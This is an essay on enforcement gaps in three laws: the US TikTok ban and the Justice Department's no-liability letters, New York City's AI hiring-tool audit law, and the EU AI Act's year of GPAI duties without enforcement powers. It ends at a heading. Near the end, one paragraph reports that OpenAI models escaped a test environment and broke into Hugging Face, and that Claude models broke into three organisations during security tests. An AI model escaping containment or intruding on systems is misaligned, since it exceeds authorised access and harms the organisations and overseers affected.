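In its 2020 memo, the EPA set general conditions for not punishing violations. In 2025 the US Justice Department went further by writing to individual technology companies that they had incurred no liability for serving TikTok, a video app that a new law forbade them to serve. Some companies had resumed service before they had anything in writing, but Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for 26 days, although the president had already suspended enforcement.

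### What the law forbade

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024 because it feared that the Chinese government could exploit TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. The Act names both companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of TikTok Under the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications* (2024). Americans could still lawfully use the app, but under the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 123*, other companies could no longer distribute, maintain or update it in the United States. This applied to app stores and to the hosting companies whose servers deliver TikTok's videos.

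The ban was to begin on 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance had given up control of TikTok's American business. The president could extend the deadline only once, by 90 days, and only if there was evidence of significant progress towards a sale, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026).

A company that broke the ban could be fined up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed or updated the app as a result. TikTok had more than 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was about $850 billion. No company would realistically pay that much, because the fine counts only the users affected by that company's own breach, and a court could set it far lower. But in the expected-penalty model, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $850 billion in five years is equivalent to a cost of about $530 million today, at a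 10% discount rate.

The firms' legal exposure would also outlast the term of the president who suspended enforcement. The general federal limitation period for civil penalties is five years, so the government could sue over a breach in February 2025 until February 2030, more than a year into the next presidential term.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected TikTok's argument that the law violated the constitutional right to free speech. The Court ruled on 17 January, two days before the ban began. The outgoing Biden administration indicated that it would not enforce the law anyway, according to Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025).

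### The 26 days

TikTok went offline at about 10:30 p.m. Eastern time on 18 January, according to Dexerto's *When did TikTok return to the App Store?* (2025). Apple and Google removed it and other ByteDance apps, such as the video editor CapCut, from their app stores.

The next morning, a day before taking office, Donald Trump promised on Truth Social to pause the law and shield companies that supported TikTok from liability. OPB's *TikTok is back online in the U.S* (2025) reported that Oracle and Akamai, which provide web infrastructure, restored TikTok's service soon afterwards. WBHM's *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores* lists Amazon Web Services among the companies that also acted promptly. The blackout lasted about 14 hours. A person close to TikTok's talks with both administrations said the post had given the web providers the assurance they needed.

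Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the post did not give them that. "These 'service providers' have lost their minds," he wrote on X (Michigan Public, 2025).

Trump signed an executive order on 20 January telling the attorney general not to enforce the Act for 75 days, but Apple and Google did not restore the app. On 30 January the Justice Department wrote to both companies that they could serve TikTok "without incurring any legal liability", according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok* (2025). Apple replied on 8 February and Google on 10 February, but the app stayed off both stores.

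The new attorney general, Pam Bondi, answered both companies on 11 February. Bondi (2025) confirmed that the promise covered ByteDance's other apps as well as TikTok. She also wrote that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against the companies for conduct between 19 January and 5 April. Both stores restored TikTok on 13 February (Hoffman, 2025, *TikTok returns to Apple, Google app stores*).

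| Date in 2025 | Assurance available | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | The outgoing administration indicates that it will not enforce the law | TikTok goes dark the next day, and Apple and Google remove it |
| 19 January | The president-elect promises a pause and a liability shield in a social media post | Oracle, Akamai and Amazon Web Services restore service |
| 20 January | An executive order suspends enforcement for 75 days | Apple and Google do not restore the app |
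| 30 January | A Justice Department letter says the companies will incur no liability | Apple and Google do not restore the app |
| 11 February | A second letter gives up the government's claims | Apple and Google restore the app on 13 February |

Apple and Google's last delay was most likely because they wanted the government to give up its claims as well as promise not to pursue them. The waiver was the most important addition to the January letter, and the companies acted within two days of getting it. The reason is still uncertain because Bondi did not repeat what they had asked for, and they may only have wanted to know which apps the promise covered.

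### Why some companies needed more assurance

The size of the possible fine does not explain why the hosting companies moved first. Their maximum fines were probably at least as large as the app stores', because a host helps deliver TikTok to everyone who opens it, whereas an app store mainly supplies downloads and updates.

The consequences of waiting explain more. Without its hosts, TikTok could not run at all, and 170 million people would have noticed. Without the app stores, people who already had the app could keep watching videos, but they could not get software updates, including security fixes (Allyn, 2025, *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores*), or buy the virtual coins they used during live streams. These problems would have grown over time, but Apple and Google still had a few weeks to negotiate.

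Oracle also had more to gain from TikTok's survival than an ordinary supplier, and perhaps more reason to trust the promise. It was already preparing a bid for the American business with other investors, under the guidance of White House officials, and its co-founder Larry Ellison was an ally of Trump. Google had a partly opposing interest, because its video service YouTube competes with TikTok. But Apple owns no comparable service and waited just as long, so rivalry cannot fully explain the delay.

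These are only five companies, and any of them may have had private assurances. Even so, Apple and Google treated the law as binding for 26 days, giving up business because of it, even though two successive administrations had signalled that they would not enforce it.

### What the letters claimed

The letters became public in July 2025. Tony Tan, a software engineer who owned shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, obtained them through a freedom of information request. According to *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025), ten companies had received letters, including Microsoft, T-Mobile and the American arm of the electronics maker LG, as well as the app stores and hosts.

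One of the Justice Department's two legal claims was that the companies had not broken the law. Trump had determined that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with his constitutional duties over national security and foreign affairs, and the department concluded that the Act, "properly read", did not intrude on his powers in those areas.

The other claim was that the attorney general could give up the government's case even if a company had broken the law. Bondi relied on her authority over all litigation involving the United States and her power to agree to settlements that limit what later officials may do. Many but not all of the letters contained this waiver. The department repeated it on 5 April, after Trump had suspended enforcement for another 75 days.

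Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, rejects both claims. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, so the president cannot set aside a commercial law because it is inconvenient for his foreign policy. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the Supreme Court let a president override a statute on foreign affairs, but it limited that ruling to the president's exclusive power to recognise foreign states and their borders.

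Rozenshtein also objects to how the department read the Act. Courts sometimes interpret an unclear statute in the way that avoids a constitutional problem, but Congress had written a specific 90-day extension with conditions attached, which leaves no room for an unwritten power to suspend the law for as long as the president likes. He thinks a later administration would probably not be bound by the waiver, so the companies were taking a risk by relying on it.

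The Justice Department has not treated the Act as void. In September 2025, its *Foreign Adversary Apps* (2025) still described the ban and named the National Security Division as responsible for enforcing it.

### When a company may rely on a promise

If a later administration sued Apple or Google, the companies could argue in their defence that the government had told them in writing to go ahead. In *Reliance on Nonenforcement* (2017), Price examines when American courts accept such a defence.

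His general rule, as in his later work on enforcement, is that such a promise does not prevent a later case, even if officials meant people to rely on it. If it did, the president could cancel any statute by inviting people to break it and then arguing that punishing them would be unfair. A president also cannot give away the next president's power to enforce the law, just as one Congress cannot stop the next from changing it.

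Price traces the rule to *United States v. Smith* (1806). Prosecutors had charged a man with preparing a private military expedition against a country at peace with the United States. He offered evidence that the executive branch had known of the plan and approved it. Justice William Paterson ruled that this made no difference, because the president had no power to authorise what a statute forbade. The president could pardon the man or drop the case, but both make sense only if a crime may have taken place.

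Courts do make exceptions, based on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which includes fair notice of what the law prohibits. Price builds his account of them on three Supreme Court decisions:

- In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), members of a state commission led witnesses to believe that they had a right not to answer questions about communist activity. The state then prosecuted them for not answering.
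- In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), senior police officers allowed protesters to demonstrate across the street from a courthouse. The state then convicted them of demonstrating "near" it.
- In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), a company charged with a pollution offence said it had relied on the responsible agency's long-standing interpretation of the statute. The trial court had wrongly refused to hear its evidence.

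In each case officials had indicated that the conduct was lawful and appeared to have the authority to say so. That is different from promising to ignore conduct they admit is illegal. Price thinks the distinction is justified because people need to be able to ask officials what the law means, and protecting those who follow the answer generally helps them comply.

The reliance must also be reasonable. Courts ask whether a person who sincerely wanted to obey the law would have accepted the assurance without inquiring further. Without this test, a president could get around the general rule by calling every promise of non-enforcement an interpretation of the law.

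Courts have mostly confined the defence to criminal prosecutions, but Price argues that it should sometimes cover civil penalties too. He would also stop the government from using information that people supplied because it had promised them leniency. He thinks a defence should sometimes be available to people who commit only secondary offences, such as a small landlord who rents a shop to a cannabis seller, and to people who relied on an enforcement ban passed by Congress, since Congress has the power to change the law. If an open policy of non-enforcement lasts long enough, he thinks it should protect people from punishment for what they did under it, which would be a narrow form of desuetude.

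### A broader defence from cannabis law

The legal scholar Mary Fan argues for protecting more people. In *Legalization Conflicts and Reliance Defenses*, she considers conduct that one authority has legalised while another still prohibits it. Her main example is cannabis, which many American states license businesses to sell even though selling it remains a federal crime. From 2009, the Justice Department told prosecutors in a series of memos to give low priority to cases against people who complied with state law.

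Fan argues that people should have a defence if the officials who enforce a prohibition have expressly accepted a conflicting law that legalises the conduct. People plan their lives and finances around such statements, and she thinks it unfair for the government to make them feel safe doing something and then punish them for it. The defence would not cover every conflict between state and federal law. When some states tried to exempt locally made guns from federal rules, federal officials openly refused to accept the exemptions, so nobody could reasonably have relied on the state laws.

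Some cannabis sellers suffered the harm that concerns Fan. In a 2012 Montana case, a federal judge acknowledged that officials' statements had been enough to convince people they could safely enter the medical cannabis business. The defendants faced felony charges, some with a five-year minimum sentence. The judge nevertheless rejected a defence based on the department's general policy, because no federal official had said that medical cannabis was legal under federal law.

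Price accepts that results like this are harsh, but thinks Fan's solution gives the executive too much power. She assumes that federal officials may accept a state's decision to legalise something, but whether they have that authority is the question in dispute. He points to the decades in which federal officials failed to protect the voting rights of Black citizens in the South. State officials who relied on that inaction had no right to keep violating those rights, because the federal executive could not authorise what federal law prohibited.

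His objection is convincing against a general defence. Fan's case is strongest for small shopkeepers who heard the president on the news and never saw the disclaimers. Price's exceptions would help only some of them.

### Whether the TikTok letters would hold up

The TikTok letters give companies a stronger legal defense than the cannabis memos in one way. The department told the companies that they had committed no violation, so they can claim to have relied on an official interpretation of the law, as the defendants did in Price's three cases. The assurance also came from the attorney general, who is in charge of enforcing the Act.

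But the companies would probably fail the reasonableness test. Price argues that companies with good lawyers should never be able to rely on an interpretation that an agency could not reasonably adopt. Apple and Google can afford some of the best lawyers in the country, and the statute, which the Supreme Court had upheld a few weeks earlier, allowed one limited extension. Their hesitation could also count against them, because it suggests they doubted that the earlier assurances were enough.

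Price's other exceptions offer app stores and hosts little help. The fines are civil, so these companies would first have to persuade a court to extend the defence beyond criminal cases. They are the Act's main targets, so they cannot claim to have committed only a secondary offence. Congress did not ban enforcement, and a year of suspensions is too short for the law to have lapsed through disuse (desuetude).

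Fan's defence fits the letters poorly too. No state or other separate authority had legalised the distribution of TikTok. A company could argue that Trump's executive order was the competing legalisation, but then the same administration would be both creating and accepting that legalisation, and the president could legalise anything. The companies also knew about the conflict and negotiated over it, so it is hard to argue that officials had misled them into breaking the law.

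The waiver needs separate consideration, because the government can normally settle its own claims. Courts also hold prosecutors to promises they make in exchange for a guilty plea or testimony, but Bondi's letters don't mention anything that Apple or Google gave in return. The companies also had little or nothing to settle on 11 February, since they had removed TikTok before the ban began. The waiver mainly covered the next seven weeks, so it was close to the advance permission that Price says officials cannot give.

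The April letters complicate this because in them the department gave up its claims over the previous seven weeks or so, when Apple and Google had carried TikTok, as well as over the new period. A court might treat the part about past conduct as an ordinary settlement or as the completion of an unlawful licence. Trump could not avoid the problem with a pardon because, according to Price, the pardon power does not cover civil offences.

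The letters considerably lowered the companies' risk without removing it. Even if they do not prevent a lawsuit, they would probably reduce the penalty. The Act sets only a maximum fine, so a judge could impose a smaller one because the attorney general had encouraged the conduct. At least one federal judge has shortened a cannabis sentence because of the Justice Department's enforcement policy. A later administration might also decide that suing over a popular app is not worth the trouble. Price notes that the government has normally kept such promises, though he feared in 2017 that political polarisation would weaken this practice.

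### The shareholder's suits and the sale

Bondi gave up only the claims of the United States, which left private parties free to go to court. In June 2025 Tan sued Alphabet in the Delaware Court of Chancery for access to its internal records. *Alphabet Investor Sues Company For TikTok Docs* (Perera, 2025) reported that he wanted to investigate whether the company was complying with the TikTok law. He alleged that Alphabet had wrongly refused his request and was still breaking the law by offering TikTok on Google Play, according to *Stockholder Of Google Parent Sues Over Denial Of Demand To Inspect Records* (Mealey's, 2025). Shareholders can use such records to argue that directors breached their duty by knowingly letting a company break the law.

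Cannabis businesses have faced a similar risk, since neighbours and competitors can sue them under federal racketeering law whatever the Justice Department's policy is. Price cites one such suit that ended in a settlement. Directors who rely on a promise from the government therefore still face the risk that others will sue the company.

Trump extended the suspension repeatedly while investors negotiated. On 22 January 2026, a year after the ban began, a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech executives sue Trump and Bondi over TikTok deal*. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% limit in the Act.

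Whether the sale complied with the law depended on more than the size of ByteDance's stake, because the Act also forbids any "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the American business, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. Under the deal, ByteDance still owns that algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, which retrains it on American users' data. ByteDance would also keep managing other important operations in the United States, according to the lawsuit described in OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026).

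Tan brought that lawsuit in March 2026 with Garrett Reid, a software engineer who owns shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company. They asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to declare the extensions and the sale unlawful and to order the attorney general to investigate violations. The Act requires such investigations, which may help them overcome the presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* that courts cannot review a refusal to enforce. In April they added a former employee as a third petitioner (*Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, 2026). He says he lost his job and his stock lost value because of the deal.

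The government has asked the court to dismiss the case without deciding whether the sale was lawful. It argues that shareholders cannot sue over a fall in the value of TikTok's competitors, and that the petitioners missed a 90-day deadline. The government counts the 90 days from an action in September 2025, while the petitioners count from when the sale was completed in January 2026. In July the court left the government's request to the judges who will hear the full case, and the case was still open in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026).

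The outcome matters to the app stores and hosts even though they are not parties. If the sale met the Act's conditions, the ban stopped applying to TikTok in January 2026, and the companies can be liable only for the year before. If it did not, they are still distributing a prohibited app, and their liability is still growing. A dismissal based on the 90-day deadline would leave open whether the sale met the conditions, and a later attorney general would have five years from each breach to sue.

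## New York City's law on AI hiring tools

Whether a company is breaking New York City's law on AI hiring tools depends partly on how much weight its recruiters give to a computer's score. This makes violations much harder to detect than in the case of TikTok, when anyone with a phone could check whether Apple and Google were carrying the app. The city has nevertheless relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law.

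### What employers must do

Local Law 144 of 2021 covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores CVs or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only on these conditions:

- An independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.
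- The employer has published a summary of the results.
- The employer has notified candidates, at least 10 business days before using the tool.

The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35/50, or 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing it. But a rejected candidate or a federal regulator could use the published ratio in a discrimination case under other laws.

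DCWP began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, after postponing the start twice. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost $547,500. The law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting, and it does not let candidates sue.

Employers have a lot of room to decide whether the law applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies exclusively on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgment. Two companies can therefore use identical software while the law covers only one of them. Outsiders have no formal way to challenge an employer's own judgment about whether it is covered.

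### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could find. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell students searched 391 employers' websites and the employers' profiles on two recruitment sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

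Only 18 employers (5%) had published a bias audit, 13 (3%) had published a notice to candidates, and 11 had done both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, could find only around 20 employers in the whole city that had published one. More audits appeared later, and researchers had found 116 by November 2024, but that is a count of audits, not employers.

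The Cornell sample was not representative. It was mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, and the researchers added some that they already knew had published audits, which probably raised the count. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

It is tempting to conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law, but the study cannot show that. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to mean that outsiders find no evidence of compliance and cannot tell whether the law applied. They list seven situations that could produce this result, only some of which are breaches:

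| What the employer did | Did it break the law? |
|---|---|
| Used no automated hiring tool | No |
| Used a tool without knowing about the law | Yes, if the law covered the tool |
| Used a tool but decided that the law did not cover it | Only if that decision was wrong |
| Used a covered tool while still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| Had a covered tool audited but kept the results private | Yes |
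| Sent the notice to applicants by email or post | No, if it also published the audit |
| Published the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |

### Ignoring the rule and arguing out of it

Twenty-six employers replied to the researchers' emails, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs to comply with the law. The researchers could not verify these answers, and employers with a defensible position were probably more likely to reply.

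Some of the 23 may have used no such software, and others may have decided that their recruiters did not give its scores enough weight for the law to apply. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* used tips from lawyers and auditors to describe interpretations that companies might be using to avoid publishing an audit. One employer in the Cornell study published its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the tool was not covered. Several told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. This does not exempt them, because the law also covers tools given more weight than any other criterion.

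A company that has never heard of the law and one that has found a reason it isn't covered can both have nothing about it on their websites, but the law has affected only the second. A company that pays a lawyer to work out whether it is covered, or gives a score less weight so that it won't be, is taking the rule into account. Candidates may benefit if recruiters really do rely less on the software, but not if the company changes only its written description of how it hires. Outsiders cannot tell which has happened.

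Other employers apparently knew the law covered them and still published nothing. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the new audits. Several audit providers described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, as Wright and colleagues report. Interviewees also thought many tools on the market, and perhaps most, had impact ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the Cornell team examined were that low. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

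The most likely explanation is that employers published good results and withheld bad ones. The evidence is not conclusive, because auditors benefit commercially if people believe hiring tools need more scrutiny, and their impression of the market is not based on a count.

Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may be advising companies that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit. They infer this from the incentives and the auditors' accounts, without having interviewed the lawyers. They also argue that a discrimination case can cost much more than the city's fines. But one of their examples, a 2023 settlement over software that automatically rejected older applicants, cost the company $365,000, less than a year of maximum fines for one violation. Such advice would therefore make most sense if the city is unlikely to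 collect its fines.

### What state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. DCWP had received two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Its commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had already told the City Council that complaints were few. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she said that DCWP lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap. She promised to continue an "education-first approach".

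The state auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public hotline, about hiring tools. Three-quarters of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI sells bias audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that hotline staff often sent callers to other agencies and told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

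DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data they used and how employers posted the results. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

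The choice of companies was a bigger limitation than the quality of the review. DCWP took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits, so even a perfect review could not have caught an employer that had not published an audit.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to develop ways of finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state auditors had identified.

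DCWP may have had more power to look for breaches than some observers thought. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement. DCWP defended its approach by citing a lack of resources, which suggests that money was the main constraint.

### Why hidden breaches produce few complaints

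Candidates must know that an employer used a hiring tool before they can complain about it. They are supposed to learn this from the notice, so an employer that fails to send one also makes a complaint less likely. Even if they learn about the tool, they cannot see how much weight the recruiters gave it, or whether the employer has an audit that it never published. A complaint made by phone also might not reach DCWP.

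Suppose that 1,000 employers broke the law, that a candidate noticed the breach at one in 50 of them, that one in ten of those breaches led to a complaint, and that a quarter of the complaints reached DCWP. The expected number of complaints is:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5

Only the last fraction resembles anything the state auditors measured, and the others are invented. With these numbers, DCWP should expect two complaints if about 4,000 employers had broken the law. If candidates noticed breaches and complained much more often, there could be two complaints with only a few dozen employers breaking the law. DCWP was right that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would probably have had little evidence either way.

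Complaints work better when the victim can see the breach. DCWP also enforces the city's pay rules for delivery workers, who can often tell when a payment is late or missing. In September 2026 it announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, including $115 million for more than 260,000 workers. Public records can also help. The FDA could write to drug companies about missing trial results because the trials were on a public register, but New York has no comparable register of employers that use hiring tools.

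Wright and colleagues recommend that such laws cover any system that turns an applicant's data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also recommend that employers submit their audits to a single public repository. The broader definition would remove the easiest argument for exemption, but the city would still have to find employers that did not disclose their use of these tools. It could start by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for vendors and users, as the state auditors did.

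Connecticut has not followed the advice about definitions. Its new AI law, which applies to hiring tools from October 2027, requires disclosure when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in altering an employment decision, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers there will also have to judge how much their software influences their decisions.

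### A new commissioner and a larger budget

DCWP's shortage of resources has begun to ease. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. In September Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. That autumn DCWP also issued a policy statement warning companies not to use algorithms in ways that might harm consumers or workers.

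The law itself has changed little. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but does not change private employers' duties. In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside DCWP, with an online complaint portal. The portal would help candidates who already suspect a breach, but others would not learn from it that a tool had rejected them.

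Law firms have nevertheless told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. DLA Piper advises them to list all their hiring software, analyse how much weight they give each tool's output and have lawyers review their existing bias audits. National Law Review warns that quiet enforcement doesn't mean an employer's legal risk is low. Lawyers benefit from such warnings, but the daily fines make this one reasonable. At the maximum rate, fines for one violation lasting from July 2023 to the end of November 2026 would total almost $1.9 million, before any limitation period excluded the oldest days. An employer that wrongly decided in 2023 that the law did not cover its software could face that liability even if it had never received a complaint.

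## The EU AI Act's year of duties without enforcement powers

New York City could have enforced its hiring law from the first day, but it mostly waited for complaints. The European Union's AI Act instead imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models a year before the European Commission could enforce them. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Providers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate and fine them began only on 2 August 2026. Until then, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, could only ask for their cooperation.

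### What providers must do

Article 53 of the Act applies to GPAI providers generally. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and its other guidance, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model for the authorities
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law
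- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used to train the model.

Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the rules on copyright and training data.

Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". The Commission's examples of such risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Providers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. They must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

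### What the Commission can do about a breach

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the AI Office gained in August 2026:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give them access, including to source code. The office can use this power if the information it has is insufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists warns it of a systemic risk.
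- Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it evaluates a model or orders any measures. If the provider offers commitments during a dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

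The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion. He gives a lower maximum of 1% for providers that withhold information. But according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, that limit comes from the rules on AI systems, and a model provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks the full 3%.

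An order to withdraw a model could cost a provider more than a fine would. Edwin Weijdema of the data protection company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

### Postponing a penalty and postponing a duty

In 2026 the EU legislature postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendments appear in the version of the Act dated 27 July, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*, so companies got the extra time less than a week before the rules would have started.

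| Part of the Act | Duties apply from | Penalties possible from | Was or is earlier non-compliance a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Older GPAI models | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | No |

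The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties themselves, so a company that ignores them until December 2027 is breaking no law. It did not delay the GPAI duties, and a company that released a GPAI model in autumn 2025 without a copyright policy was in breach from the day of release.

The extra time for older models also postpones the duty, but it probably covers few of the most capable models now on the market, because developers replace their leading models so often. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini advise providers in WSGR Data Advisor to check which of their models qualify and to document the reasons.

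### Whether the Commission can fine breaches from the gap year

No court has yet had to decide whether the Commission can fine a provider for a breach that began and ended before August 2026. The Commission said that during the year before its enforcement powers began, providers of the most advanced models "must comply with their obligations". A fine for that period would therefore not punish conduct that was lawful at the time. The Commission could also argue that every provider knew how large the fines would be, because the Act was published in 2024.

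A provider could reply that no fine was available when the breach took place. EU law does not allow a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of an offence, which on this argument was zero. The argument looks stronger for a breach that ended before the Commission's powers began. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, covers limitation periods for fines. But a limitation period only restricts how long an authority can wait, and would not by itself give the Commission a power to fine that it had lacked.

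The answer matters less for breaches that continued after the Commission gained the power to fine. If a provider should have published a training-data summary in September 2025 and still had not done so on 3 August 2026, the Commission could fine it for being in breach that day. But the size of the fine depends partly on how long the breach lasted, and the provider would no doubt argue that only the time from August 2026 should count.

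In the expected-penalty model, a one-year delay alone makes little difference. At a 10% discount rate, a fine that comes a year later costs about 9% less today. The year without enforcement mattered more because providers knew exactly when it would end. If the Commission cannot penalize breaches from that year, a provider that cared only about money would have complied just before 2 August 2026 and saved the cost of compliance until then.

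Some descriptions of the year were less strict than the Commission's guidance. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in March that an AI Office official wanted providers to be more proactive "even though they don't have to immediately". Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, calls the year a "grace period" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers that heard such descriptions could easily have thought the duties were postponed.

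The legal question may soon matter in practice, because two of the best-known AI safety incidents took place just before the gap year ended. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. A European association of small technology companies called the timing of the Hugging Face intrusion "an uncomfortable coincidence", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). To fine either company over these incidents, the Commission will have to defend a penalty for conduct during the gap year or show that a failing, such as a poor risk assessment, continued after 2 August.

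### Who signed the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind providers whether or not they sign.

The Commission offered better treatment to providers that signed the Code. In its announcement, reproduced by EUbusiness, it promised that the AI Office would spend the first year helping providers comply, "in particular those who adhere" to the Code. Christoph reports that under the Commission's guidelines signatories receive more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail.

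Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

Signatures are weak evidence that the law changed what companies do. Several of these developers already tested their models for dangerous abilities and published safety policies before the Act applied to them. By Adams's test, a developer that would have done the same anyway is not obeying the rule. Outsiders also have difficulty checking the safety documents, because providers send their safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports to the AI Office through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's guidance on submitting documents.

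### Training data as a better test

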